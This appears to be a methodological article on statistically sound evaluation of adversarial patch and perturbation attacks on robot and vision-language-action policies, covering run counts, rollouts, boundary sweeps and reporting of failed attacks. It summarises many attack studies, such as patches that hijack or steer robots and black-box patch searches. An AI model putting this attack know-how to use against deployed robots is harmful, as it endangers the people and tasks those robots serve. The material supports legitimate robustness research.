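A pilot of twenty runs is feasible when each run is a new patch search against an existing victim. If each run requires retraining a large policy, the pilot alone would be larger than most published experiments, so a researcher can instead take $\sigma$ from a similar study and calculate $n$ for a range of values around it.

Small samples can also produce false positives. Colas and colleagues compared an algorithm with itself, using five runs in each group, and got p = 0.031. At a 5% significance level, a valid test gives a false positive once in 20 tries, but some tests do so more often. When Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into small groups, a bootstrap test with five runs per group found a difference about 10% of the time.

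### Why intervals seem to settle at five

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence intervals narrow with more runs. Their paper, *CRAX*, presents a fast simulator for training robots to complete tasks within safety limits. They trained policies with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, then calculated how far the 95% interval extended on either side of the average score, as a percentage of that average. Across the tasks, this margin fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it only slowly, and they chose ten for their main results.

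The curve flattens around five seeds largely because of the formula for a t interval, so the flattening doesn't show that five seeds are enough. The interval's width is proportional to $t_{n-1}/\sqrt{n}$, which halves between three and five runs and then takes about eight more runs to halve again. An interval may still be too wide when extra runs no longer narrow it much. With ten seeds, the CRAX intervals extended about 5% either side of the average on two navigation tasks, but about 30% on three others.

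On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three. According to Tomilin and colleagues, the first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 did not match them. Even with normally distributed results, three runs have a 22% chance of showing less than half the true standard deviation, and a researcher could not tell from those three results alone that this had happened. With five runs, the chance is 9%. These chances can be higher if results fall into two groups, as Sahu and Pandey's seemed to.

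Ranking many methods can take far more runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how many seeds it takes to rank reinforcement-learning algorithms reliably. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 standard environments, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew smaller samples from these results and treated each sample as a separate study.

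With 100 seeds per combination and equal weight on every environment, the confidence intervals for overall performance were still about 0.15 wide, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. With fewer seeds, the intervals also missed the true value more often than they should. Jordan and colleagues conclude that finding significant differences could take hundreds to thousands of seeds per combination.

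Not every attack experiment needs hundreds of runs. The comparison of eight algorithms did because several performed similarly and the intervals had to allow for many comparisons at once. The power formula also gives large numbers when a difference is small relative to the scatter. Detecting a difference of a quarter of $\sigma$ takes about 250 runs per method, and a tenth takes about 1,600. If an attack raises the failure rate by two standard deviations, about five are enough.

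### Counting rollouts

Robotics papers more often discuss the number of rollouts, which determines how precisely they measure one patch against one victim. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives each policy ten rollouts per task. The paper warns that this leaves a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 rollouts for conclusions about a single task.

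Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calculated similar numbers for research on robot hands. Among the surveyed papers that report the number of real trials per condition, the most common number was ten. The table combines these calculations with two others. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the number needed to distinguish 60% from 70%, and Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, a benchmark on a real robot arm, gives the number needed to detect a 5-point difference.

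| Aim | Start states | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One rate near 50%, within 20 points | – | 21 |
| One rate near 50%, within 10 points | – | 93, or about 100 |
| One rate near 50%, within 5 points | – | 381 |
| Separate 50% from 70% | Different for each policy | 93 per policy |
| Separate 50% from 70% | Shared | 57 per policy |
| Separate 60% from 70% | Different for each policy | 356 per policy |
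| Detect a 5-point difference | Shared | 600 to 1,500 per policy |

The comparisons assume 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and the same numbers apply to two patches tested on one policy. Shared start states reduce the number of runs needed only to the extent that the two sets of results are correlated. Abuelsamen's figure of 57 assumes that the two policies get different results from 30% of start states. At 20% the figure falls to 37, and at 50% it rises to 96, where sharing start states saves no runs.

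A more detailed measure than success or failure can also reduce the number of runs needed. Arkhangelskiy timed each policy on each operation and compared the full distributions of times. With 25 and 30 rollouts per object, this detected differences between two pairs of policies where success rates did not. But the test responds to any difference between the distributions, so a separate comparison is needed to show which policy is better.

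None of these numbers establishes how many runs a claim about an attack method needs. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, illustrate how much the two counts can differ. They had two robots open doors and drawers in randomly arranged shelves. A seed fixes each shelf's arrangement, so the shelf is the unit of replication and the attempts on it correspond to rollouts.

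For drawers, one robot made 88 attempts on six shelves and the other made 288 on eight. With 80% power and a 10% false-positive rate, the smallest detectable difference was 23 percentage points. If all 376 attempts had been independent, the binomial formula would have given about 11 points. Gläßer and colleagues estimate that halving the detectable difference would take about four times as many shelves. More attempts on the same shelves could not halve it, because variation between shelves limits how small the detectable difference can get.

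### Stopping early

If each run takes a lot of compute, a researcher may want to check the results along the way and stop once they look convincing. With an ordinary test, this raises the false-positive rate, because every check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. If two attacks are equally good and the researcher tests at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at at least one of them is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the researcher keeps adding runs and checking.

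Sequential tests set a stopping rule that allows for repeated checks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for comparing robot policies, and it works like a bet. To test whether attack A is better than attack B, the researcher starts with a score of $X = 1$. After each pair of trials, with results $r_A$ and $r_B$ between 0 and 1, the score becomes

$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}}\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_A - r_B)\bigr),$$

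where the stake $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes it before seeing the pair. The test stops in favour of A when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% false-positive rate.

If A is no better than B, each bet loses money or breaks even on average, whatever the stake. A gambler who starts with one dollar then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so the researcher can check the gambler's total, $X$, after every pair. With a stake of 0.5, $X$ grows by half when A succeeds and B fails, halves when B succeeds and A fails, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins without a loss bring $X$ above 20, so the researcher can stop. With a stake of 1, five wins would be enough, but a single loss would reduce $X$ to zero for good.

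Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to existing results from five simulated and five physical tasks. A conventional comparison would have used 2,000 simulated rollouts and 500 physical ones. When the sequential tests scored each rollout only as a success or failure, they saved 25% to 35% of the simulated rollouts and 16% to 25% of the physical ones. With partial credit for completing some steps of a task, the savings rose to about 70% and 45%. An attack could also receive partial credit, for example based on how far the bowl lands from the plate. The test would then compare average disruption, which can differ even when two attacks have the same success rate.

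These savings apply to rollouts with fixed policies, and the guarantee holds only if the trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that a sequential test must account for dependence between jobs in the same run. For a claim about attack methods, each trial should be a complete run, and the result $r$ should be that run's success rate.

This test is slow to detect small, consistent differences. If A beats B by exactly 5 points in every pair of runs, $X$ grows by at most 5% per pair, so it takes at least 62 pairs to reach 20. The power formula gave 16 runs per method for a 5-point difference with $\sigma = 0.05$. The sequential test needs more runs because Snyder and colleagues designed it to be valid for any distribution of results between 0 and 1, while the formula assumes a known, small scatter.

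Abuelsamen points out that a Wilson interval is valid only if the number of trials was fixed in advance. After a sequential test, which can stop early, the researcher should instead report a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid no matter when the experiment stops.

### When retraining costs too much

Training 88 large VLA policies to compare two attacks is beyond most laboratories, and even five may be too many. Jordan and colleagues accept this objection for reinforcement learning. They argue that rigorous rankings are often too expensive and that researchers should also run controlled experiments on narrower questions. Expense is a good reason to train fewer victims, but retrained victims still differ from one another just as much, so an experiment with fewer of them has to support a narrower claim or accept a wider interval.

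Researchers can often get more from the same budget by attacking every victim with both methods. In the example with $\sigma = 0.3$, if the two success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across victims, about 24 victims attacked with both methods give the same power as 90 attacked with only one each. The saving disappears if some victims are weak against one attack and others are weak against the other.

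They can also divide the budget better between runs and rollouts. Let one run, including training and the patch search, cost as much as $R$ rollouts, and let each run get $m$ rollouts. By the variance formula for the mean success rate, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

$$m = \sqrt{R\,\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and a run that takes as much compute as 300 rollouts, the best choice is 30 rollouts per run. Every row in this table uses the same total compute, equivalent to 3,300 rollouts.

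| Runs | Rollouts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 points |
| 3 | 800 | 14 points |
| 5 | 360 | 11 points |
| 10 | 30 | 8 points |

If retraining makes a run take a hundred times as much compute, as much as 30,000 rollouts, the best number of rollouts per run rises only tenfold, to 300. Thousands of rollouts per run are therefore rarely worthwhile for a claim about a method, unless runs hardly differ. A similar formula gives the best number of patch searches per victim. If training a victim takes as much compute as 25 searches, and success varies as much between searches on one victim as between victims, the best number is five.

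Testing even a second victim can show that one victim is a poor guide to the rest. If the standard deviation between victims is 30 points, two victims have a 64% chance of differing by more than 20 points, which would be enough to show this. A smaller difference is weaker evidence that victims are similar, because it would still occur 36% of the time with that much variation.

A researcher with only one victim policy can still repeat the patch search and estimate how well the method works against that policy, with an interval calculated over the searches. If the researcher also runs only one search, the result applies only to one patch on one policy. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from data collected on the robot itself, reports that each of its real-world policies comes from one training run and that its error bars describe variation in the evaluation, not between training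 runs. An attack paper could similarly write: "Ten patch searches against one released copy of this policy gave an average success rate of 58%. The interval covers new searches against this copy, and we did not test retrained copies."

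## How should a sweep that looks for a boundary be designed?

A sweep measures attack success under several conditions, with enough runs in each to average out chance differences between victims and between searches. Designing one takes four steps: choosing the variable and the success level, running a coarse pilot, fixing the protocol, and testing densely with fresh seeds around the point where success crosses the chosen level.

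### From a coarse pilot to a dense sweep

In the kitchen experiment, the variable could be the width of the patch, and the level could be a 50% attack success rate. The researcher also has to decide whether to search for a new patch at every width or print one patch at several sizes. A new search at each width measures what an attacker limited to that width can do, while resizing one patch measures only how well that image works at different sizes.

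A perturbation budget needs the same care. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested attacks on the readings that simulated landers and cars receive. Its budget limits the change to each reading separately for agents that choose from a list of actions, but limits the combined size of all the changes for agents with continuous controls. With the lander's eight readings, the same budget allows a combined change up to 2.8 times as large under the separate limit, so the same threshold would mean different things for the two kinds of agent.

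The success level is hard to choose when the robot often fails without any attack. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, OpenVLA failed in 48.1% of rollouts on the Long suite with no patch and in 74.9% with a patch of random noise. If the boundary were set at a 50% failure rate, the random patch would already cross it. Using a targeted or clean-conditioned success rate reduces this problem.

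Another solution comes from psychology. Researchers who measure the faintest tone a person can hear have to allow for lucky guesses, so they fit a curve with a floor and a ceiling:

$$p(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x).$$

For a patch attack, $\gamma$ is the failure rate with a harmless patch, $\lambda$ is the share of rollouts in which the strongest attack does not cause a failure, and $F$ rises from 0 to 1 as the attack gets stronger. The threshold is the strength at which $F$ reaches 50%, where the failure rate is halfway between its floor ($\gamma$) and its ceiling ($1-\lambda$). On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA's failure rate with random noise was 34.8%, so with a ceiling of 100% the halfway level would be 67.4%. A larger harmless patch hides more of the scene and can raise the floor, so every patch size needs its own control.

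The definition of success can also move the boundary. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models, counts an attack on the car's planned path as successful if the path moves by at least 1 metre on average. It reports that the choice of limit substantially affects the success rate.

The pilot covers a wide range with few runs, for instance seven widths from 1 to 7 centimetres, two victims and ten rollouts per patch. It should include sizes at which the attack almost always fails and sizes at which it almost always works. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a policy under attack completed no tasks at either of two budgets, 4/255 and 8/255 of the pixel brightness range. The robot's movements deviated from normal by nearly the same amount at both, which suggests that 4/255 is well past the threshold, but the threshold could be anywhere below that. A pilot that included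 1/255 and 2/255 might have found it.

After the pilot, the researcher writes down the sizes to test, the controls, the analysis, and the numbers of victims, searches and rollouts, and then keeps to that plan. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) is a good example of the detail needed for a single condition. It specifies 50 rollouts for each of ten tasks, a patch covering 5% of the image, a new random position for every rollout and a time limit for each suite.

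The main sweep then uses new victims and new searches. The researcher chose its sizes because the pilot's success rates at those sizes were near 50%, and some of those rates were near 50% by luck. Reusing the pilot runs would carry that chance error into the final estimate.

### How far the threshold moves between runs

A simple model for the main sweep is

$$\operatorname{logit} p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_{\text{victim}} + v_{\text{attack run}}.$$

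Here $p$ is the success rate of one patch against one victim at width $x$, and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when $p$ is 50%. The slope $\beta_1$ determines how quickly success rises with width. The term $u$ is positive for a victim that is easier to attack than average, and $v$ is positive for a search that found a stronger patch than average. This model is a mixed-effects logistic regression.

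Success reaches 50% at $-\beta_0/\beta_1$ in a typical run, where $u$ and $v$ are both zero, and at $-(\beta_0+u+v)/\beta_1$ in any particular run. If $\beta_0 = -6$, $\beta_1 = 2$ per centimetre, and $u+v$ has a standard deviation of 1, the typical threshold is 3 centimetres, and the threshold varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $1/2 = 0.5$ centimetres.

About 95% of runs therefore have thresholds within 1 centimetre of the typical one. A threshold of 3 centimetres in a single run is compatible with a typical threshold of roughly 2 to 4 centimetres. More rollouts from that run would not narrow this range.

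| Patch width | Weak run (u + v = −1) | Typical run | Strong run (u + v = 1) | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 5% | 12% | 27% | 16% |
| 2.5 cm | 12% | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 cm | 27% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 3.5 cm | 50% | 73% | 88% | 70% |
| 4 cm | 73% | 88% | 95% | 84% |

The average rises a little more slowly than any single run, because it mixes runs with different thresholds. This effect can be much stronger. Suppose every patch goes from 10% to 90% success within about 0.2 centimetres, and the thresholds still have a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. The average then takes about 1.3 centimetres to rise from 10% to 90%. At 3 centimetres the average is 50%, but about four in ten runs succeed at least 90% of the time and another four in ten succeed at most 10% of the time.

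A paper should therefore report both the average curve and the threshold of every run. The average curve describes a single search against an unknown robot, but it would mislead an engineer who wants a safe limit on patch size, because about one run in 40 has a threshold below 2 centimetres. It also understates what an attacker can do by searching repeatedly. If all the variation came from the searches, the best of five searches would have an average threshold of about 2.4 centimetres.

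The model assumes that a patch's strength on the logit scale is the same at every width. If a new search is run at each width, $v$ changes from one width to the next, so the curve for a single victim can be jagged even if the average is smooth.

### Varying conditions together

Sweeping each of two variables while holding the other fixed can give the wrong boundary. Suppose a patch in the kitchen works when the camera sees at least 9 square centimetres of it. A square patch viewed straight on needs to be at least 3 centimetres wide. A 6-centimetre patch covers 36 square centimetres, so it works until the camera is about 75° from straight on, where the visible area has shrunk to a quarter.

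The boundary is a curve in patch width and viewing angle, and neither of those two sweeps tested the combinations that would reveal it. A 4-centimetre patch seen at 70° shows only 5.5 square centimetres and fails, although the researcher might conclude from the sweeps that the attack works for patches wider than 3 centimetres and angles up to 75°.

To test for this, a researcher varies both conditions and adds their product to the model:

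$$\operatorname{logit} p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_1x_2 + u + v.$$

The last coefficient, $\beta_3$, measures the interaction, meaning how much the effect of one condition depends on the other.

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, fitted a model like this without the terms for victims and attack runs. The experiment involved no attack. A simulated arm with a hand-written controller picked up objects of varying mass and friction and put them down again. In 20,000 episodes with one type of arm, success reached 50% when friction was

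$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m},$$

where $m$ is the object's mass in kilograms. For a 0.1-kilogram object, the formula gives a friction threshold of 0.43. For a 1-kilogram object it gives 0.82, although Kim's text says 0.62. Above about 1.4 kilograms, the threshold exceeds 1.2, the highest friction tested. Kim also reports a friction threshold for all objects together, 0.49 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.55. That interval looks precise, but the threshold is wrong for both light and heavy objects.

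Attack strength and defence can also interact. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* found that its defended policy led the undefended one by 10 percentage points at a budget of 0.20 and by 33 points at 0.30. A test at one budget would have given a poor estimate of the defence's value at the other.

Testing every combination of seven sizes and five angles would take five times as many rollouts as testing the sizes alone. Fewer rollouts are needed if each one uses its own combination and the model is fitted to all the results together. Kim used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly over each variable by dividing its range into as many slices as there are samples and using every slice once.

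### No crossing, or more than one

A logistic curve with one slope can cross 50% only once, so the researcher should compare it with the raw success rate at each strength, in case the rate rises and then falls. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a sphere with an optimised texture near a simulated two-armed robot. The sphere did the most harm at a radius of 3 centimetres and less at 1, 2 and 5 centimetres. They suggest that small spheres cover too few pixels, while large ones often extend outside the camera's view.

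The method of optimisation could also explain this peak. Yang and colleagues optimised the texture for a 3-centimetre sphere, with random scale changes of up to 20% in either direction. If they reused that texture on the other spheres, the 3-centimetre sphere had an advantage. A new search at each radius would separate the two explanations. It would also show whether the pattern holds for other textures, since Yang and colleagues used their ten evaluation seeds only to test the finished texture, not to repeat the search.

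Small perturbations can help a robot. In Mohan and colleagues' tests, one lander agent's score, averaged over the attack budgets, was 28% to 47% higher than its score without an attack. They explain that this agent was weak to begin with and that small disturbances sometimes improved its score before larger ones ruined it. A researcher who assumed that stronger attacks always do more harm would misread such results.

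If success crosses the chosen level more than once, the paper should report every crossing and retest the sizes where success dipped, using new seeds. If success never reaches the level, the paper can report that the threshold lies above the largest size tested. If the largest patch was 7 centimetres wide, for example, extending the fitted curve to 9 centimetres relies entirely on the model's assumed shape.

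### False positives across many cells

Testing many settings in a sweep also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. Suppose a researcher compares the attack with a harmless patch at seven sizes and tests each at the 5% level. If the attack has no effect at any size and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is still 30%.

Mohan and colleagues' sweep covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. If nothing had any effect, testing each combination at the 5% level would give about ten false positives. Their main table highlights the best defence for each of 18 agent-attack pairs but gives no uncertainty intervals. For one lander agent, averaging recent readings raised the score under attack from 79.3% to 80.5% of the unattacked score. A difference this small could easily be luck, especially after choosing the best of several defences.

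The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With seven sizes, each test would need a p-value below 0.007, and with 192 combinations, below 0.0003. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but each test needs more runs to detect the same effect.

It is usually better to estimate the boundary by fitting one curve with one threshold to all the sizes than to report the smallest size with a significant effect. That smallest size depends on the number of runs, since smaller patches become significant with more runs even though the attack has not changed. A surprising result in a single cell, such as a dip at one size, is worth testing again with fresh seeds before anyone tries to explain it.

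### What a full sweep costs

A sweep might use seven patch widths, ten victims, three attack runs per victim and 20 rollouts for each patch at each width. That takes 7 × 10 × 3 × 20 = 4,200 attacked rollouts. Testing a harmless patch at every width for each victim adds 1,400 rollouts, and two clean runs for each victim add 400, for a total of 6,000.

If $u$ and $v$ contribute equally to the variation in the invented example, this sweep would locate the typical threshold to within about 0.3 centimetres. Nearly three-quarters of the variance in that estimate comes from having ten victims, and most of the rest from having three searches per victim. Cutting the rollouts from 20 to 5 would reduce the total number of attacked rollouts to 1,050 and widen the interval by only about 4%. The 20 rollouts are still useful for estimating each run's own threshold, because the cut would roughly double that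 estimate's standard error, from about 0.12 to 0.23 centimetres.

Training and searching can take far more computation than the rollouts. Kim adapted the VLA model GR00T N1.6 to LIBERO's Spatial suite in just under three hours on one graphics processor, so ten copies would take about 29 hours, though this would repeat only the last stage of training. Smaller policies can be quick to train from scratch. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a study of attacks that steer a robot, no policy took more than four hours to train.

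The time needed for the attack runs varies even more. The method in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* takes about 50 seconds to produce a patch. Producing a new patch for every width would require 210 searches, which would take about three hours. Yang and colleagues needed about a week to optimise their texture. At that rate, 30 textures would take more than half a year on one processor, and 210 would take about four years.

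Adaptive sampling reduces the computation needed by using early results to decide where to test next. Finding the boundary is a form of level-set estimation, which means finding where an unknown function crosses a given value. *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025) describes a method for functions that are noisy or take a lot of computation to evaluate. The method adjusts where and how precisely it evaluates the function, so it uses less computation in places that are clearly on one side of the boundary.

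In the invented example, a rollout at the 50% point gives nearly twice as much information about the threshold as an average rollout across seven widths from 1.5 to 4.5 centimetres. The researcher could run the 140-rollout pilot and then test only three widths around the crossing. This takes 1,940 attacked rollouts instead of 4,200, and 104 searches instead of 210 if every width needs its own patch. The interval for the threshold stays at about 0.3 centimetres either side. The researcher can't cut the number of victims in the same way, because testing fewer widths doesn't reduce the variation between them.

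The main risk is that a poor pilot estimate puts the dense region in the wrong place. With only two pilot runs, the estimate of the threshold has a standard error of at least 0.35 centimetres, so a dense region 1 centimetre wide would miss the typical threshold about one time in six. A wider region or more pilot runs would reduce this risk. Keeping some rollouts at the extreme widths helps detect a second crossing.

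Psychologists often use an even simpler adaptive method called a staircase. The experimenter weakens the stimulus after each success and strengthens it after each failure, so the tests gather around the 50% point. When changing the strength needs no new search, as with viewing angle, a researcher could run one staircase for each pair of patch and victim. But a staircase relies on success rising steadily with strength. If the success rate crosses 50% at two strengths, the staircase may settle on one and never reach the other.

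Kim tested a moderate form of adaptive sampling. Kim first ran 10,000 episodes for one type of arm, spread over the whole range of conditions, then divided each variable's range into ten parts, kept the parts where success was between 30% and 70%, and ran another 10,000 episodes where they overlapped. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, rose from 0.754 to 0.780. But the second model also had twice as much data, so the increase does not show that focused sampling was better than running another 10,000 evenly spread episodes.

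Only 31.1% of the second-stage episodes fell in the zone where success was between 30% and 70%. This may be because Kim chose the range of each variable separately. A friction level with 50% success overall may combine light objects the robot almost always lifts with heavy ones it almost never lifts.

Adaptive sampling also changes what the overall success rate means. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of episodes in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. The overall rate of 48.6% mostly reflects where Kim chose to sample, so it isn't an estimate of how often the arm succeeds under ordinary conditions.

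### What published sweeps support

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how an attack weakens as the camera sees it from a steeper angle in *Beyond the Patch*. They trained a simulated gripper with a camera on its wrist to reach for a soup can, then added either a flat patch or a textured bottle that drew the gripper towards it. They ran 500 episodes in each of eight angle ranges, starting only where the policy could succeed without an attack.

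For the flat patch, targeted success fell from 54.8% at 20–30° to 46.4% at 30–40°, so it crossed 50% near 30°. The untargeted rate fell more slowly and crossed 50% near 60°. For the bottle, targeted success crossed 50% at about 56°, but the untargeted rate stayed at 55% or more at every angle, so its boundary lies outside the tested range.

These crossings apply to the patch and policy that Lee and colleagues tested. Near its crossing, the flat patch's untargeted rate fell by only 0.3 points per degree. If another search changed that rate by 5 points, the boundary would move by about 17°. The targeted rate was steeper, so the same change would move its boundary by about 6°. Repeated searches would show whether changes of this size are common.

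Lee and colleagues also varied the robot's starting distance. The bottle's targeted success rose from 61.6% at 25–36 cm to 97.4% at 69–80 cm. It averaged 80.4% in this sweep but 57.9% in the sweep over angles, presumably because the two covered different mixtures of conditions. Varying angle and distance together could show whether the boundary in angle moves with starting distance.

The attack proposed in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* was stronger when the attacker could see more opening frames. Its success rate crossed 50% between 10 and 20 frames on the Spatial and Goal suites. On Object and Long, it was already 83.2% and 71.0% with 10 frames, so the 50% thresholds for those suites lie below the tested range. Reporting a single threshold for all tasks would hide this difference.

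On three suites, success was also 1.0 to 1.4 points lower with 40 frames than with 30. The paper suggests that a longer prefix leaves less of a short task to disrupt. With 1,000 rollouts per figure, chance alone could produce differences this large, so the result needs no explanation yet.

Han and colleagues swept the number of queries that an attacker without access to the model's internals can make in each step of the search. Success rose from 49% with 128 queries to 100% with 2,048. Because 49% is so close to 50%, a different search could easily cross 50% with fewer than 128 queries. A rival attack's success rate stayed between about 40% and 48% across the tested range.

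| Sweep | Condition varied | Repeats reported | Location of the 50% boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Viewing angle, eight ranges | 500 episodes per range | About 30° to 60°, or outside the range, depending on the object and measure |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | Frames seen: 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1,000 rollouts per suite | Between 10 and 20 on two suites, below 10 on two |
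| *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* | Pixel budget: 4/255, 8/255 | Three seeds on each of four suites, 50 episodes each | Below 4/255 |
| Yang and colleagues | Radius of a sphere, 1 to 5 cm | Ten evaluation seeds | Not estimated; strongest effect at 3 cm |
| Mohan and colleagues | Budget, five values from 0 to 0.05 | Three seeds of 40 episodes; six trained agents | Not estimated; one summary score per curve |

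Mohan and colleagues ran by far the most episodes of these attack studies, 115,200. But their three seeds only change which episodes are sampled, and each of the six agents comes from a single training run. The study also reduces each curve to the area under it. An agent whose score collapses suddenly can have the same area as one whose score declines steadily, so the area cannot be used to locate a boundary.

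Many papers do not vary patch size. *VLA-Hijack* (2026), *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, and *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* all use patches that cover 5% of the image, so together they give results for only one patch size.

### From one policy to a general claim

A boundary measured on ten retrained copies of one policy applies only to that policy, on the tested tasks and in the tested simulator. A general claim requires a sample of policies, tasks and simulators. The researcher first defines the group that the claim covers, for example publicly available VLA policies for single-arm tabletop tasks, and then draws policies and tasks from it.

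In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, patches of the same size had very different effects on three policies. OpenVLA failed in every rollout on all four suites. OpenVLA-OFT failed more than half the time on three suites, and π0 on only one. Averaged over the suites, the failure rates were 100%, 64.8% and 46.1%. A t interval over the three policies runs from about 2% to more than 100%, so we can conclude very little from these results about VLA policies in general.

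Adding victims to a sweep helps only if they add designs. *VLA-Hijack* tests one patch method on 12 victims, but they represent only three designs. The sweep also has to measure transfer between designs for each attack. In one comparison in *One Patch, Many Policies*, Cosmos Policy completed only 1 of 60 rollouts with each of the paper's own two patches, although both were found using a different policy. With a patch from the rival PASA-KV method, it completed 33 of 60.

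A researcher could draw tasks from a large collection instead of choosing familiar ones. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 simulated tasks, with ways to disturb an agent's observations, actions and surroundings. Not every task supports every kind of disturbance, so the researcher would have to draw from those that support the attack being studied.

Simulators can matter as much as policies. Kim's adapted copy of GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO rollouts but in none of 68 scenes in Isaac Sim, another simulator. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the objects, table layouts and cameras also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the simulator's effect. Whatever the cause, an attack could not have lowered the policy's success rate in the Isaac Sim scenes, and a boundary measured in LIBERO would not have applied there.

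*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes an attack that changes the invisible shape a simulator uses to calculate contact with an object. The paper calls the attack simulator-agnostic because many simulators store that shape separately from the visible one. This is a good reason to expect the attack to be possible in other simulators, but its success rate, and any threshold for how much the shape must change, still have to be measured in each one.

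A claim about real robots needs tests on real robots. Lee and colleagues printed textured cubes and cylinders and ran 30 trials with each shape in each of two settings. In the first setting, targeted success was 60.0% for cubes and 73.3% for cylinders, against 71.6% and 76.2% in simulation. In the second, it was 50.0% and 53.3%, against 72.8% and 75.4%. With 30 trials, a rate of 50% has a 95% Wilson interval from 33% to 67%.

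These trials show that the attack can work on a real robot, but they did not repeat the sweep over angles. A drop of about 20 points at every angle would move the point where the bottle's targeted success crosses 50% from 56° to about 18°, because the simulated curve is nearly flat between those angles.

Yang and colleagues tested their sphere on five tasks with a real robot. The sphere lowered the success rates of two policies by 25.6 and 31.8 points, about 82% of the drop in simulation. However, the real robot also succeeded less often than the simulated one without the sphere, so its success rate had less room to fall. Relative to the success rate without the sphere, the drops were 59% and 53% on the real robot and 54% and 51% for the same tasks in simulation, so the attack was at least as effective on the real robot by this measure. Yang and colleagues don't report how many trials they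 ran, so the uncertainty is unknown.

A hardware check of a boundary needs only part of the sweep. In the invented example, the researcher could test widths of 2, 3 and 4 centimetres, where a typical run should succeed about 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. Thirty trials at each width would easily distinguish the smallest patch from the largest. Dividing those trials among several patches from separate searches would also show whether the result depends on one unusually effective print, and a harmless patch of each size would serve as a control.

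## How should a failed attack be reported?

Suppose a patch search in the kitchen experiment fails, and the robot keeps putting the bowl on the plate. A researcher could draw any of four conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This run failed | A record of the run, and checks that the attack and the measurement worked |
| This method usually fails | Many independent runs, with a limit on the share that would succeed |
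| No attack within this budget works | A proof, or a test of every change the budget allows |
| The policy is robust | A stated attacker (goal, knowledge and allowed changes), then a proof or complete test for that attacker |

A policy that withstands one attack method may still fail under another. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, optimised patches on LIBERO's Spatial suite and tested them on the other suites. On the Object suite, the policy π0 succeeded in 95% of rollouts without a patch, and in 97% and 95% with patches from two published methods. A patch from a third method, VLA-Hijack, cut its success to 25%, so someone who tested only the first two could have concluded that π0 was robust.

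### What repeated failures rule out

Let $q$ be the share of attack runs that would succeed if the researcher could repeat the search without limit. A run succeeds if its patch meets a standard fixed beforehand, such as making the robot fail in at least half of 100 rollouts. The chance that $k$ independent runs all fail is $(1-q)^k$. The 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

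$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect.

| Failed runs, with no successes | Upper limit on the share that would succeed | Rule of three (3/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
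| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |

A method that works in six searches out of ten could still fail three times in a row. After ten failures in a row, the method's success rate could still be about one in four. At that rate, an attacker who ran ten more searches would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

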